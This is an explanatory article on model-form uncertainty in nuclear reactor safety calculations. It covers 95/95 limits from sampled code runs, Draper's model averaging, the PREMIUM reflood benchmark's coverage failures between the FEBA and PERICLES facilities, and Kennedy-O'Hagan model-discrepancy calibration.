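# Model-form uncertainty and unknown unknowns in risk calculations that propagate only parameter uncertainty

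## What a propagated uncertainty band contains and what it leaves out

Model-form uncertainty is uncertainty about whether a model has the right equations, rather than the right numbers in them. Unknown unknowns are causes, phenomena or accident scenarios that the analysts have not thought of. Both matter in safety work because engineers use computer models to predict events they cannot stage at full scale, and then have to state how wrong the prediction might be. A common way to do this is parametric uncertainty propagation, in which analysts give each uncertain input a probability distribution, randomly draw a value for every input, run the model, and repeat. They then report the spread of the results as the uncertainty.

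That spread comes entirely from the inputs. If the model omits a physical process, every run omits it, and the runs can all give nearly the same wrong answer. The same problem arises in spaceflight and in the newer field of AI risk modelling, but it is easiest to see in reactor accidents because nuclear engineers have described the method and its conditions in unusual detail.

### How an accident code works

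A water-cooled power reactor contains thousands of thin metal tubes, called cladding, filled with uranium fuel. In a loss-of-coolant accident (LOCA), a pipe breaks and the core loses the water that carries heat away from the tubes. The fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, so the tubes get hotter. Regulators limit the peak cladding temperature, which is the highest temperature the tubes reach. The US limit is 2,200 °F (1,204 °C).

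Analysts predict that temperature with a large computer program called a code. They divide the plant into cells, such as a stretch of pipe or a slice of the core. The code calculates the mass, momentum and energy in each cell over small steps of time, and whatever leaves one cell enters its neighbour. These conservation equations are hardly disputed, but they do not determine how fast heat passes from a hot tube into boiling water, or how hard a stream of steam pulls on droplets, because that depends on events far smaller than a cell.

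Closure laws are formulas, fitted to experiments, for quantities that the conservation equations contain but do not determine. Brown, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Best Estimate Plus Uncertainty Analysis of Departure from Nucleate Boiling Limiting Case*, used a code that solves separate mass, momentum and energy equations for liquid, vapour and droplets in every channel between the fuel rods. The code also includes models of heat transfer from the wall, drag between the phases, droplet breakup and the front along which water rewets hot metal. Which formula applies depends on the flow pattern.

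*Inverse Uncertainty Quantification using the Modular Bayesian Approach based on Gaussian Process* (2018) explains that the developers of a closure law studied its accuracy in a particular experiment. A user who applies a code containing that law to a different system does not know how accurate the law is there.

### From sampled inputs to a 95/95 limit

Regulators once handled these uncertainties by requiring pessimistic assumptions throughout. Since 1989, US rules have also allowed applicants to use a realistic code if they identify and assess the uncertainties in its results. Engineers call this approach best estimate plus uncertainty, or BEPU. *Uncertainty Analysis Becoming Common Practice in Safety Assessment* (Glaeser, 2010) reports that the change revealed large margins below the temperature limit, and that many US utilities then applied to run their reactors at higher power. The width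 of the uncertainty band can therefore affect how much power a reactor is allowed to produce.

Analysts choose a plant, an accident and the output that matters. They pick the uncertain parameters and give each a distribution, then sample all the parameters together and simulate the whole accident for each set of sampled values. The usual target is a 95/95 limit, a value that, with 95% confidence, bounds 95% of the outputs the model would give under the assumed input distributions.

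This takes only 59 runs. Let q be the temperature below which 95% of the code's outputs fall. One random run lands below q with probability 0.95, and N independent runs all land below it with probability 0.95^N. The hottest of the N runs therefore lies above q with probability 1 − 0.95^N, which is 94.9% for 58 runs and 95.2% for 59. So the hottest of 59 runs is a valid 95/95 limit for any continuous output distribution and any number of varied inputs.

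Brown and colleagues applied the method to a broken steam pipe, an accident in which a film of vapour can form on the fuel rods and cut off their cooling. They ran 59 simulations of the full core with the coolant pumps working and 59 with them stopped, and found margin in both cases. The limit from each set of simulations applies only to that pump condition.

### The condition attached to the limit

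Write y for the real peak temperature, M for the code, x for the conditions of the accident and θ* for the best values of the code's parameters. Then

y = M(x, θ*) + δ(x)

where δ is the model discrepancy, the difference between reality and the code's output at its best parameters. *Application of the Modular Bayesian Approach for Inverse Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) attributes it to missing or insufficient physics, numerical approximation and other errors of the code, and holds that it always exists, because a computer model is a reduced representation of reality.

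The 59 runs sample M at many values of θ and of the uncertain parts of x, but none of them includes δ. A 95/95 limit on the code's output is therefore a 95/95 limit on the real temperature only if δ is zero and the accident that happens is the one modeled. (A negative δ would do no harm, since the code would then overpredict the temperature.) If the code's predictions are 80 °C too low in every case, the analysts should report a limit 80 °C higher than the one they have, but they cannot detect this error from the scatter of their runs.

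In *Regulatory Challenges Posed by the “Best-estimate Plus Uncertainty” Methodologies*, Mendizábal and Pelayo (2008), two engineers at Spain's nuclear regulator, attribute the uncertainty in a calculated result to imperfect knowledge of the inputs and to the imperfection of the model itself. Some settings, such as cell size and time step, have no true value and exist only because the model is imperfect. Their analysis fixes these settings at values that make the result more pessimistic, then explicitly treats all the uncertainty as coming from the inputs. This is a reasonable way to handle cell sizes, but it does not account for a process that the equations omit.

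The result also depends on the assumed scenario. Mendizábal and Pelayo define the safety margin as the probability that the output stays under its limit given that a particular accident has occurred. Analysts build that accident to be worse than most others with the same starting event, for example by assuming extra equipment failures, but the probability does not cover accidents that start some other way. Glaeser, reporting a pipe-break analysis for a German reactor, claims only that the limit covers the combined influence of "all considered uncertainties".

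Running the code more times does not relax the condition. Additional runs reduce the sampling uncertainty in the 95/95 limit, but they do not change the distribution of the code's output. With 59 runs, the limit is the hottest run, and a new run would fall below it with probability 59/60, or about 98%. With more runs, analysts can use a lower-ranked run as the limit, which approaches the code's true 95th percentile. Increasing the number of runs from 59 to 59,000 will therefore usually lower the reported temperature, but it does not change δ.

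Runs that crash during sampling can provide some evidence of model error. Mendizábal and Pelayo advise rerunning them with a different time step. If they still fail, the model has shortcomings, and the analysts should tell its developers. If the developers judge that the fault does not endanger the simulation as a whole, the analysts may replace the failed input with a new random one. This advice is practical, but the band does not reflect the replacement, and what the failure revealed about the model is preserved only as expert opinion.

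### Parameter, model and completeness uncertainty

Nuclear risk analysts usually divide the uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge into parameter, model and completeness uncertainty. A band calculated by propagating only parameter uncertainty leaves out the other two. Bensi, Mohammadi and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty in External Hazard Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*, trace this division to Vesely and Rasmuson in the 1980s. The terms come from probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which calculates accident frequencies from event trees and fault trees whose branches have probabilities, but they apply equally well to a temperature calculation.

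Parameter uncertainty is uncertainty about numbers such as a failure rate, a conductivity, or the factor in front of a closure law. It normally assumes a particular model, since a parameter has no meaning outside the equation that contains it. Sampling handles this part of the uncertainty well.

In its narrower sense, model uncertainty arises where analysts could represent some aspect of the plant in several ways and none is clearly more correct than the others. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses this sense in NUREG-1855 (2017), the guidance that sets out the three classes. One of its examples is how a coolant pump's seals behave after they lose cooling. Bensi and colleagues use a wider sense that also includes the difference between a model's prediction and reality. The wider sense matters here because a model can be wrong even when engineers all agree on it.

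Completeness uncertainty concerns what the analysis leaves out. Analysts may omit a known contributor to risk because the plant has no earthquake model yet, because nobody has a good method for the effects of ageing or poor organisation, or because they judged the contribution negligible. They can then try a pessimistic side calculation to show that the omission could not matter much. Other contributors are missing because nobody has recognised that they exist. Analysts cannot do such a calculation for these unknown unknowns, and the NRC leaves them to safety margins and similar protections.

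A band from sampled inputs can be well made, but it measures only the uncertainty that comes from the parameters. Readers misinterpret it when they take its upper edge as a limit on how severe the accident could be.

### What a multiplier can and cannot express

Practitioners can reasonably reply that they already account for error in closure laws. They put a multiplier in front of each formula, give it a distribution, and sample it along with the other inputs. If a heat-transfer law might be off by 30%, the multiplier ranges from 0.7 to 1.3, which turns uncertainty about the model into uncertainty about a parameter. Glaeser accordingly describes uncertainty analysis as covering model uncertainties as well as the initial and boundary conditions of the accident.

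Current codes are built to let users adjust their physical models. *Towards Improving the Predictive Capability of Computer Simulations* (2021) used TRACE, the NRC's system code, which lets users add to or multiply 36 physical-model parameters from the input file. An earlier sensitivity analysis had identified the five that mattered most for a set of experiments on the share of steam in a heated fuel bundle, and the fitted uncertainties for all five were expressed as multipliers on the standard values. *SAPIUM*, a 2023 guidance report from the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, derives input uncertainties from the mismatch between simulations and experimental data, and multipliers fitted that way carry some real model error into the band.

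The NRC acknowledges that there may be no precise distinction between parameter and model uncertainty when changing a parameter subtly changes the form of the model. Propagated bands can therefore contain some model uncertainty, and the objection to them has to be that they contain only the kind that a multiplier can express.

A multiplier changes the size of a term but not its shape. In an invented example, a closure law gives a heat-transfer rate of 100 at low flow and 200 at high flow, while the true rate is 150 at both. Correcting the first value takes a factor of 1.5, and correcting the second takes 0.75. A range from 0.75 to 1.5 includes both factors, but each run draws one factor and applies it everywhere, so no run has the right rate at both flows. The resulting band may still cover the true peak temperature, but only by chance, and it might not in a plant where low and high flow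 follow each other in a different order.

A process for which the code has no equation is harder to account for, because there is no term to multiply. No setting of the code's 36 adjustable parameters will produce that process, although adjusting one of them may reproduce its effect in the experiment used for fitting. The band also leaves out uncertainty about how to divide the plant into cells. Glaeser notes that in all the international exercises in which several teams calculated the same experiment or reactor event, users of the same code got different results because they had divided the plant differently and chosen different options.

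How much this matters in practice is an empirical question that depends on whether factors fitted in one test facility hold in another. SAPIUM's sponsors hoped that better fitting would bring progress on extrapolating to the power plant, so they did not regard extrapolation as a solved problem.

### Adding the variance between models

Where analysts can name rival models, they can do better than choosing one. The statistician Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, objected to the habit of searching for a single best model and then proceeding as if it were known to be correct. He proposed giving each candidate i a probability πᵢ and averaging over all of them. If model i predicts a mean μᵢ with variance σᵢ², and μ is the weighted average of the means, the total variance is

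V = Σ πᵢσᵢ² + Σ πᵢ(μᵢ − μ)²

The first sum is the variance within each model, averaged across models, which sampling the parameters estimates. The second is the variance between models. Using only one model sets the second sum to zero, "often inappropriately" in Draper's words.

In an invented example, model A predicts a peak cladding temperature of 950 °C and model B predicts 1,100 °C. Parameter uncertainty gives each prediction a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 50 °C. The analysts trust A more, so they give it a weight of 0.7 and B a weight of 0.3. The weighted mean is 995 °C. The variance within models is 50², or 2,500. The variance between models is 0.7 × 45² + 0.3 × 105², or 4,725, which is nearly twice as large. The total variance is 7,225, so the overall standard deviation is 85 °C, compared with 50 °C from parameter uncertainty alone.

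The tail changes far more than the width.

| | Model A alone | A and B, weighted 0.7 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 950 °C | 995 °C |
| Standard deviation | 50 °C | 85 °C |
| 95th percentile | 1,032 °C | 1,148 °C |
| Chance of exceeding 1,204 °C | about 2 in 10 million | about 0.6% |

Almost all of that 0.6% comes from model B, which exceeds the limit about 1.9% of the time and has a weight of 0.3. The weights are disputable judgments, but the conclusion does not require B to be likely. If B's weight is cut to 0.05, the chance of exceeding the limit is still about 1 in 1,100, thousands of times the figure from A alone. A test of the 95th percentile passes in both columns. Running model A a million times would make the 1,032 °C estimate very precise but would not move it closer to 1,148 °C.

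Workshop papers collected by the Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA, 2013) include a method for reactor thermal-hydraulic codes that handles alternative models by switching between them during a run, letting the user select one, or mixing them.

The formula covers only models that someone has listed. A possibility with a prior probability of zero keeps a probability of zero whatever the data show, and Draper accepts that analysts will always have to assign zero to most of the conceivable models because there are too many. Even for a sequence of ten yes-or-no outcomes, the space of possible probability models has more than 1,000 dimensions, and ten observations are too few to distinguish among them. He advises looking for plausible models that make different predictions, so that the list at least covers the extremes. If two models omit the same process, the difference between their predictions gives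 no information about that process.

Draper's own test case was a forecast of oil prices. In 1980 a working group at Stanford University ran ten econometric models under twelve scenarios. Under the reference scenario, the models averaged about $39 a barrel for 1986, with a 90% range across models of roughly $27 to $51. The actual price was about $13. The range included disagreement between models but left out the other eleven scenarios, one of which resembled what happened, and the error each model would make even under the right scenario. When Draper added these, using weights and error sizes he chose himself, the standard deviation came to about $30, with scenarios and models each contributing about 40% of the variance. He argued that this spread could have been calculated in 1980 and would have led decision makers to hedge far more. Even so, the actual price fell just below the first percentile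 of the wider forecast, which was about $14.

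## How uncertainties fitted in one reflood facility fared in another

From 2012, sixteen organisations worked together to check whether multipliers fitted in one test facility hold in another. According to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Post-BEMUSE Reflood Model Input Uncertainty Methods (PREMIUM) Benchmark* (2017), they fitted ranges for their multipliers to tests in a facility called FEBA, then used those ranges to predict tests in a second facility, PERICLES, without seeing the measurements. If the ranges had captured the codes' errors, about 94.5% of the PERICLES measurements would have fallen inside the calculated bands, but only 65% did.

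PREMIUM followed the BEMUSE benchmark, in which teams applied BEPU methods to an experiment simulating a large pipe break and then to the Zion power plant in the United States. The teams relied heavily on expert judgement to set the ranges of their inputs. BEMUSE ended in 2011 with the conclusion that the methods were mature enough for licensing, but its participants also asked for more work on the input ranges, and PREMIUM took up that work.

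### Reflood and the two facilities

Reflood is the stage of a loss-of-coolant accident in which emergency cooling water rises back into the hot core. A large break empties much of the cooling system within tens of seconds. Emergency pumps refill the bottom of the reactor vessel, and water then reaches the tubes in the core. These are so hot that a film of steam keeps the water off the metal. Higher up, a flow of steam and droplets slowly cools the tubes. Once a stretch of tube is cool enough for water to touch it, its temperature falls abruptly. The boundary between wet and dry metal, called the quench front, moves slowly up the core.

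The tubes reach their highest temperature above the front, well before they quench. That temperature depends on how much water the steam carries upwards and how well the mixture cools the metal. Codes therefore need closure laws for heat transfer from the wall, heat transfer between steam and droplets, and the drag between steam and droplets (interfacial friction). The teams attached most of their multipliers to these laws.

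FEBA contained 25 full-length electric heater rods in a square bundle. Its operators heated the rods to about 800 °C in still steam, then fed in water from below at about 40 °C. The six tests combined two inlet speeds (3.8 and 5.8 cm per second) with three pressures (2.2, 4.1 and 6.2 bar).

PERICLES was larger, with 357 heater rods in three assemblies side by side. The operators could heat the middle assembly more strongly than its neighbours, which made steam and water flow sideways between them. Its six tests started from lower temperatures, 475 or 600 °C in the middle of each assembly, and ran at 3 or 4 bar. Both facilities are simpler than a reactor, and the organisers expected an average experienced user to have no trouble modelling FEBA.

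### Working backwards from errors to ranges

Inverse uncertainty quantification runs parametric propagation backwards, from the errors in a code's outputs to ranges for its inputs. Let e be a measured temperature minus the calculated one, and let s be the change in the calculated temperature per unit change in a multiplier α, whose standard value is 1. If the code responds roughly in proportion, the multiplier that would have given the right answer is

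α = 1 + e/s

Suppose the code predicts a temperature 40 °C too low, and raising a heat-transfer multiplier by 0.1 lowers the prediction by 20 °C. The sensitivity s is then −200 °C per unit of multiplier, and lowering the multiplier from 1 to 0.8 matches the measurement. Other measurements give other values, and their scatter gives a range for the multiplier.

Most teams varied several multipliers, so each measurement gave them one equation with several unknowns. For two multipliers it reads

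e ≈ s₁(α₁ − 1) + s₂(α₂ − 1)

Many pairs of values satisfy this, and each method needs further assumptions to divide the error between the multipliers. CIRCÉ, developed by the French atomic energy commission (CEA), assumes that the multipliers are independent and follow normal or log-normal distributions. It estimates the centre and spread that make the observed errors most likely. FFTBM, a method from the University of Pisa, changes one multiplier at a time until a measure of the mismatch between calculation and experiment passes a set threshold. Other teams adjusted their ranges until the bands enclosed the data.

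A fitted range depends on which other multipliers were included in the fit, as well as on the closure law it multiplies. If a team leaves drag out of its list of multipliers, the error caused by drag ends up in the heat-transfer range. An analyst who uses that range with a different list has no good reason to expect it to work. The Nuclear Energy Agency warns that using fitted ranges outside the conditions of the fit may give completely misleading results.

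### Coverage in FEBA and PERICLES

Each team was told to run its code 200 times, sort the results for each output, and use the 5th and 195th values as the edges of the band. A new run of the same model falls inside such a band with probability (195 − 5)/201, or 94.5%. (Three teams used fewer runs in some or all cases, with expected coverages between 95% and 98%.) A measurement should fall inside the band about as often if it behaves like one more run of the model.

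France's nuclear safety institute, IRSN, counted how often the measurements fell inside the bands. It used 24 cladding temperatures and quench times for FEBA and 36 for PERICLES.

| | FEBA | PERICLES |
|---|---|---|
| Expected with 200 runs | 94.5% | 94.5% |
| All measurements | 83% | 65% |
| Cladding temperatures | 88% | 60% |
| Quench times | 77% | 70% |

The FEBA figure is below expectation even though the teams had fitted their ranges to FEBA tests. Part of the shortfall arose because three organisations fitted only cladding temperatures. Two of them, both CIRCÉ users from Korea, had never checked their multipliers against quench times and missed them. The third, Tractebel of Belgium, had wider bands that enclosed the quench times.

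In PERICLES, about one measurement in three fell outside the band, when only one in 18 should have. Coverage of the 36 individual outputs ranged from 37% to 87%, below the expected figure in every case. The 70% coverage for quench times also comes from a lenient count. Some calculations ended before the rods had quenched, so the band had no upper edge, and IRSN counted any measurement above the lower edge as covered.

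Every team predicted the same six tests, so these percentages do not come from hundreds of independent trials, and one badly described test could have caused many of the misses. The percentages also combine misses above and below the bands, although only the upper edge matters in a licensing case. They are evidence that the bands misstated the codes' accuracy, but they do not measure how often a 95/95 limit would fail.

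The teams' results varied widely around the average. CEA compared the complete temperature histories with the bands and judged that six of the 16 PERICLES contributions enclosed the data satisfactorily, three did so most of the time, and seven generally did not. All six successful contributions had wide or very wide bands, but the German safety organisation GRS also produced very wide bands and still missed the data because its central calculation was poor.

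IRSN also checked whether the teams' bands were compatible with each other. For each of the 36 PERICLES outputs, no single value lay inside every team's band, so at least one band had to miss the experimental value, whatever it was.

The results may also understate the spread of the calculations. When runs crashed, two teams replaced them with new ones. The Nuclear Energy Agency records the objection that very high cladding temperatures can cause a crash in reflood, so replacing the run may remove an extreme result from the sample. An analyst could instead keep the run and estimate the temperature it would have reached.

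### Why the fitting method mattered more than the code

The results varied mainly with the fitting method. The organisers had expected them to vary with the code, since each code has its own closure laws. When IRSN split the PERICLES scores into CIRCÉ users and everyone else, the variance between the two groups was ten times the variance within them. Users of the same code appeared at both ends of the ranking.

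The ranges for interfacial friction show how this came about. The values below multiply the standard law in each code.

| Team | Code | Fitting method | Fitted range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEA, France | CATHARE 2 | CIRCÉ | 0.73 to 0.77 |
| Bel V, Belgium | CATHARE 2 | CIRCÉ | 0.076 to 0.079 |
| IRSN, France | CATHARE 2 | DIPE (counts the data covered) | 0.1 to 7.3 |
| Polytechnic University of Catalonia and regulator, Spain | RELAP5 | CIRCÉ | 0.87 to 1.37 |
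| Tractebel, Belgium | RELAP5 | Adjusts ranges until bands cover the data | 0.7 to 3.4 |

CEA and IRSN fitted the same friction model, in the same version of the same code, to the same six experiments. The upper limit of CEA's uncertainty range is 1.05 times the lower limit, while for IRSN the ratio is 73. The two ranges cannot both describe the model's uncertainty well. The organisers attribute the gap mainly to the two methods' assumptions about dependence between parameters.

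With these data, such assumptions could matter a lot. Friction affects cladding temperature indirectly, by changing how much water is near the rods, so one cannot tell from a temperature record alone whether the drag or the heat transfer was wrong. Pressure drops along the bundle depend more directly on friction. The Nuclear Energy Agency calls it an error to leave them out of the fit, but only three teams included them, and CEA and IRSN were not among those three.

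The shape of the distribution also affected the bands. The Spanish team later repeated its FEBA fit with FFTBM, using the same code and multipliers. The multiplier on heat transfer in film boiling, the regime in which steam separates the water from the metal, ranged from 0.75 to 1.37 with CIRCÉ and from 0.59 to 1.26 with FFTBM. Expert judgement had given 0.4 to 2. The two fitted ranges are similar, but FFTBM gave wider temperature bands, which enclosed more of the PERICLES data. One reason is that FFTBM users sample their ranges evenly, while CIRCÉ's log-normal distribution puts most samples near the middle. The experiments had not established either shape. The comparison is imperfect because the FFTBM fit used one FEBA test and the CIRCÉ fit used six.

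The Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute similarly compared CIRCÉ with its own method, which uses closely related mathematics. The results were nearly identical, but this agreement is weak evidence for them because both methods make the same assumptions. Neither set of bands enclosed the PERICLES data.

### Recalibration and the narrowest ranges

CIRCÉ can do more than estimate a spread. It can also move the centre of a multiplier's distribution away from 1, which amounts to recalibrating the code. If the distribution has mean m and standard deviation σ, the mean squared distance from the standard value is

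E[(α − 1)²] = σ² + (m − 1)²

An analyst who keeps the centre at 1 has to put this whole quantity into the spread, whereas one who recalibrates treats the second term as a known correction and leaves only σ² as uncertainty. CEA's friction multiplier had a centre of 0.75 and a standard deviation of roughly 0.01, so it was typically 0.25 from the standard value, about 25 times the uncertainty that remained after recalibration. This calculation ignores the other multipliers in the fit, but it shows that most of the width came from the offset between the fitted centre and 1.

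Bel V set the friction at about 8% of the code's standard value and claimed this was accurate to within 2%. The organisers judged such ranges physically unrealistic because they were narrower than the measurement error. They put the likely error in FEBA's pressure-drop readings, for instance, at around 10%.

Small ranges of this kind could still have worked if the correction had carried over to PERICLES, but often it did not. In most teams' uncorrected calculations, the quench front moved too fast in FEBA and too slowly in PERICLES, so a correction that slowed the front would improve the FEBA predictions and worsen the PERICLES ones. In several cases, the recalibrated code produced a narrow uncertainty band around a prediction that was worse than the uncorrected one.

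CEA repeated its fit with the centres held at their standard values. The FEBA bands widened slightly and still enclosed nearly all the data, and the PERICLES bands improved greatly. CEA did this after the blind exercise, so it is weaker evidence than a prediction would have been. However, the Russian reactor designer OKBM had made no recalibrated calculation with its KORSAR code, and its PERICLES bands were better than those of most CIRCÉ users.

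The Nuclear Energy Agency recommends against recalibration because developers have already tuned a best-estimate code against many experiments, and an analyst should not override that work with a few tests from one facility. The advice fits the results, though it does not make the codes more accurate. Without recalibration, a systematic error is treated as part of the random spread and widens the uncertainty band in both directions, which is a sensible precaution when nobody knows the direction of the error in the next facility.

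### Two teams with the same code and method

CEA and Bel V used the same version of CATHARE 2 and the same fitting method, so comparing their results directly shows the user effect, the part of a result that depends on who set up the calculation. Before any fitting, CEA calculated a peak cladding temperature of 931 °C for the reference FEBA test, and Bel V calculated 877 °C. The whole bundle was rewetted after 429 seconds in CEA's calculation and after 516 seconds in Bel V's.

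The two teams also made different choices in the fit. CEA applied its friction multiplier only to the droplet flow above the quench front, while Bel V applied one to friction throughout the bundle. CEA fitted the position of the front, and Bel V fitted the times at which the rods quenched. None of these choices is obviously unreasonable, and the benchmark had no agreed guidance that ruled any of them out. The teams' bands differed significantly, and neither team's bands enclosed the PERICLES data.

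All 13 teams modelled the reference test, a single bundle of 25 rods, and their calculated peak temperatures ranged from 858 to 958 °C. This 100 °C spread came from differences in codes and users, before anyone sampled an uncertain parameter. One team's 95/95 limit includes none of it unless that team varies its own modelling choices. The fitting methods were meant to reduce the role of judgement, and to some extent they did, but they also moved much of it to the selection of multipliers, outputs and tests.

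### Different facilities or the wrong model form?

The organisers attribute the poor PERICLES results mainly to differences between the facilities. FEBA's rods started hotter, so the water had more heat to remove and the tests lasted longer. FEBA's water was also generally colder. PERICLES was bigger and had sideways flow, which FEBA's single bundle in a closed housing could not reproduce. On this view, the multipliers failed because the teams used them in conditions that the FEBA data did not represent.

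This explanation is largely compatible with model-form error. The difference between the facilities explains why the codes' error changed, but not why they had an error that could change. A closure law with the right form and the right inputs would need the same multiplier in both facilities, however hot the rods were at the start. If the best multiplier changes with the conditions, the law has the wrong dependence on those conditions. In the notation of the previous section, the discrepancy δ(x) varies with x, and the teams measured it at one set of x and used it at another.

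The reversal of the quench-front error fits this reading well. A multiplier that slows the front in both facilities cannot correct a predicted front that is too fast in one and too slow in the other, much as no single multiplier could correct the invented heat-transfer law at both low and high flow. The pressure results also fit it. Predictions were worse for the one PERICLES test at 4 bar, but the FEBA tests ran from 2.2 to 6.2 bar, so a lack of data at that pressure cannot be the reason.

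Even so, PREMIUM does not prove that the closure laws were at fault, because too many other things changed between the two facilities:

- Four teams switched to three-dimensional models for PERICLES and most others to several linked channels. Such models contain laws for sideways flow that FEBA could not inform, and uncertainty about those laws is ordinary parameter uncertainty that the teams had left out.
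- Several teams used far coarser cells. Bel V went from 46 levels along the rods to 11.
- Users of RELAP can choose between two wall heat-transfer formulas, depending on whether they model sideways flow. A team could therefore fit a multiplier to one formula in FEBA and apply it to the other in PERICLES.
- Some teams blamed an incomplete description of PERICLES, including the heat lost through its housing.

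IRSN tried to avoid the first problem by using a one-dimensional model for both facilities, arguing that the FEBA ranges could not otherwise be applied to PERICLES. Its uncertainty bands enclosed the PERICLES data. But because the friction multiplier could vary from 0.1 to 7.3, the bands would have enclosed many other possible results too, so this is weak evidence that the transfer was sound.

The experiments could have separated some of these causes. Two of the six PERICLES tests heated all three assemblies equally, which should have weakened the sideways flow. If sideways flow was the main cause of the poor coverage, coverage should have been better in those two tests. The organisers plotted coverage for each test but did not discuss this comparison.

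A cleaner design would also have held back some FEBA tests. Each team could have fitted three and predicted the other three blind before moving to PERICLES with the same cell sizes. Failure on the held-back FEBA tests would have counted against the fitting method, while failure only on PERICLES would have counted against the transfer. The FFTBM users came close to this design by accident, because the software they received could handle only one test. The University of Pisa and Shanghai Jiao Tong University fitted their ranges to a single FEBA test, and their bands enclosed all six FEBA tests and later PERICLES. Both had wide bands, however, and nobody tried this with the methods that produced narrow ones.

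Using more facilities would also help. Heo, Kim and Lee (2018), in *Validation and uncertainty quantification for FEBA, FLECHT–SEASET, and PERICLES tests*, added a third reflood facility to the two in PREMIUM. They attribute prediction uncertainty to numerical methods and scale effects as well as to physical models and test conditions. Multipliers cannot account separately for numerical and scale effects. The next section covers Bayesian methods that can, by including an explicit discrepancy term.

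### Checking the data before relying on the fit

PREMIUM's participants proposed a common procedure, which ten organisations developed into the SAPIUM guidance of 2023. The NEA describes the guidance as a set of steps and requirements, not a ready-to-use method. In PREMIUM's version, analysts first define the plant, the accident and the outputs that matter, and rank the physical phenomena by importance. They then assemble experiments, fix the version of the code, fit the ranges to some of the experiments and test them on the rest. They should also divide the plant and the test facilities into cells consistently, which many PREMIUM teams had not done even between two facilities.

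The step most relevant to PERICLES is checking whether the experimental database is adequate. A database is representative if its experiments resemble the conditions of the intended application, and complete if they cover every important phenomenon. FEBA alone would have failed both criteria as a basis for predicting PERICLES, because its starting temperatures were too high and it had no sideways flow. The organisers could have known this beforehand from the drawings and test conditions, without running a code.

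An adequacy check of this kind would prevent the most obvious misuse of fitted ranges, but it depends on experts' ranking of phenomena. If they leave a process off the ranking, the check will not reveal that the database lacks data on it. Judging whether the data are representative also requires deciding which differences matter, and the teams agreed on little even about friction, a familiar process.

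The check is harder for a reactor than it would have been for PERICLES. FEBA's heater rods had nickel-chromium cladding filled with magnesium oxide, whereas a reactor's rods contain uranium fuel, and the thermal properties of the filling significantly affect rewetting. Coverage fell from 83% to 65% between the two test facilities, even though both used electric heater rods and simulated the same phase of an accident. That drop can't be used to estimate coverage in a power plant, but it gives little reason to expect better coverage there, because a reactor differs more from the test facilities than they do from each other.

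The follow-up project, ATRIUM, applied the SAPIUM guidance between December 2021 and November 2025. Its first two exercises dealt with critical flow, the maximum rate at which coolant can escape through a break, and with heat transfer after a surface has dried out. The third used data from the Large-Scale Test Facility in Japan, which reproduces a whole reactor cooling system at a scale of 1 to 48. Because many phenomena interact in an integral test like this, it is a more demanding check of fitted ranges than another rod-bundle test.

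According to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *ATRIUM Project spotlights best practices in nuclear thermal-hydraulics uncertainty quantification*, members had produced more than 15 conference and journal publications by the final meeting in November 2025. Participants at the meeting discussed results from the second and third exercises, measures for judging whether a band is valid, and improvements to the SAPIUM guidance. The agency's account gives no coverage figures to compare with PREMIUM's 83% and 65%, and the final report was still being prepared then.

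## The model-discrepancy term and the simple machine example

The PREMIUM teams expressed their codes' errors as ranges for multipliers, and ranges fitted in one facility often failed in the next. Statisticians have another option, which is to give the error a term of its own. Kennedy and O'Hagan proposed this in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (2001), and much later work starts from their equation:

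zᵢ = M(xᵢ, θ) + δ(xᵢ) + εᵢ

Here zᵢ is a measurement under known conditions xᵢ, and εᵢ is its error. As before, M is the code, θ its unknown parameters and δ the model discrepancy. Kennedy and O'Hagan estimate δ from the measurements together with θ. (Their original version also multiplies the code's output by an unknown constant, which the applications below drop.)

Nobody knows the shape of δ in advance, so they represent it by a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. Before any data arrive, the analysts treat the value of δ at each x as normally distributed, usually with mean zero and some standard deviation s. They also assume that values at neighbouring conditions are correlated. A common choice for the correlation between δ(x) and δ(x′) is

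exp(−(x − x′)²/ℓ²)

where ℓ is a correlation length. With ℓ = 2, values one unit apart have a correlation of 0.78, and values five units apart have one of 0.002. An error measured at one condition is therefore good evidence about δ nearby and almost no evidence about it far away. *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model* (2017) gives two practical reasons for using a Gaussian process: its functions can be made smooth, and its predictions take relatively little computing.

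To fit the equation, analysts first run the code at a planned set of conditions and parameter values. A reactor code is too slow to run at every step of the fit, so they use these runs to train an emulator, a fast statistical approximation that predicts the code's output at untried settings. Then they choose prior distributions for θ, s and the measurement error. Bayes' rule weights each combination of θ and δ by its prior probability and by how well it explains the measurements. In the reactor applications, the variance of the mismatch has separate parts for measurement error, discrepancy and emulator error. The analysts draw samples from the resulting posterior distribution, each containing a value of θ and a function δ. To predict a new test, they add the discrepancy δ to the code's output at θ.

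### More data, and a more confident wrong answer

Brynjarsdóttir and O'Hagan (2014) tried the method on a machine simple enough to check by hand. An operator puts in effort x and the machine does an amount of work y. The model assumes that work is proportional to effort, y = θx. The real machine loses some work to friction, and its output is

ζ(x) = 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x)

The true value of θ is 0.65, the rate at which the machine converts effort to work when the effort is very small. With this value, the model predicts 2.60 at x = 4, but the machine delivers only 2.17.

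The lecture slides *Inverting an Imperfect Model* (O'Hagan, 2015) show the results of fitting a straight line through the origin without δ. The table gives the estimate of θ, with its standard deviation in brackets.

| Number of measurements | x from 0.1 to 2 | x from 0.1 to 4 | x from 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
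| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

With 91 measurements between 0.1 and 4, the 95% interval runs from about 0.55 to 0.59, and the true value lies more than six standard deviations above the estimate. In the first column, 31 measurements happen to give almost the right answer, and collecting more moves the estimate away from it. The limits in the bottom row also differ from each other, because the best-fitting straight line has a different slope in each range. An analyst with data from only one range would not see this difference. O'Hagan notes that even for this machine, seeing any curvature takes a lot of data.

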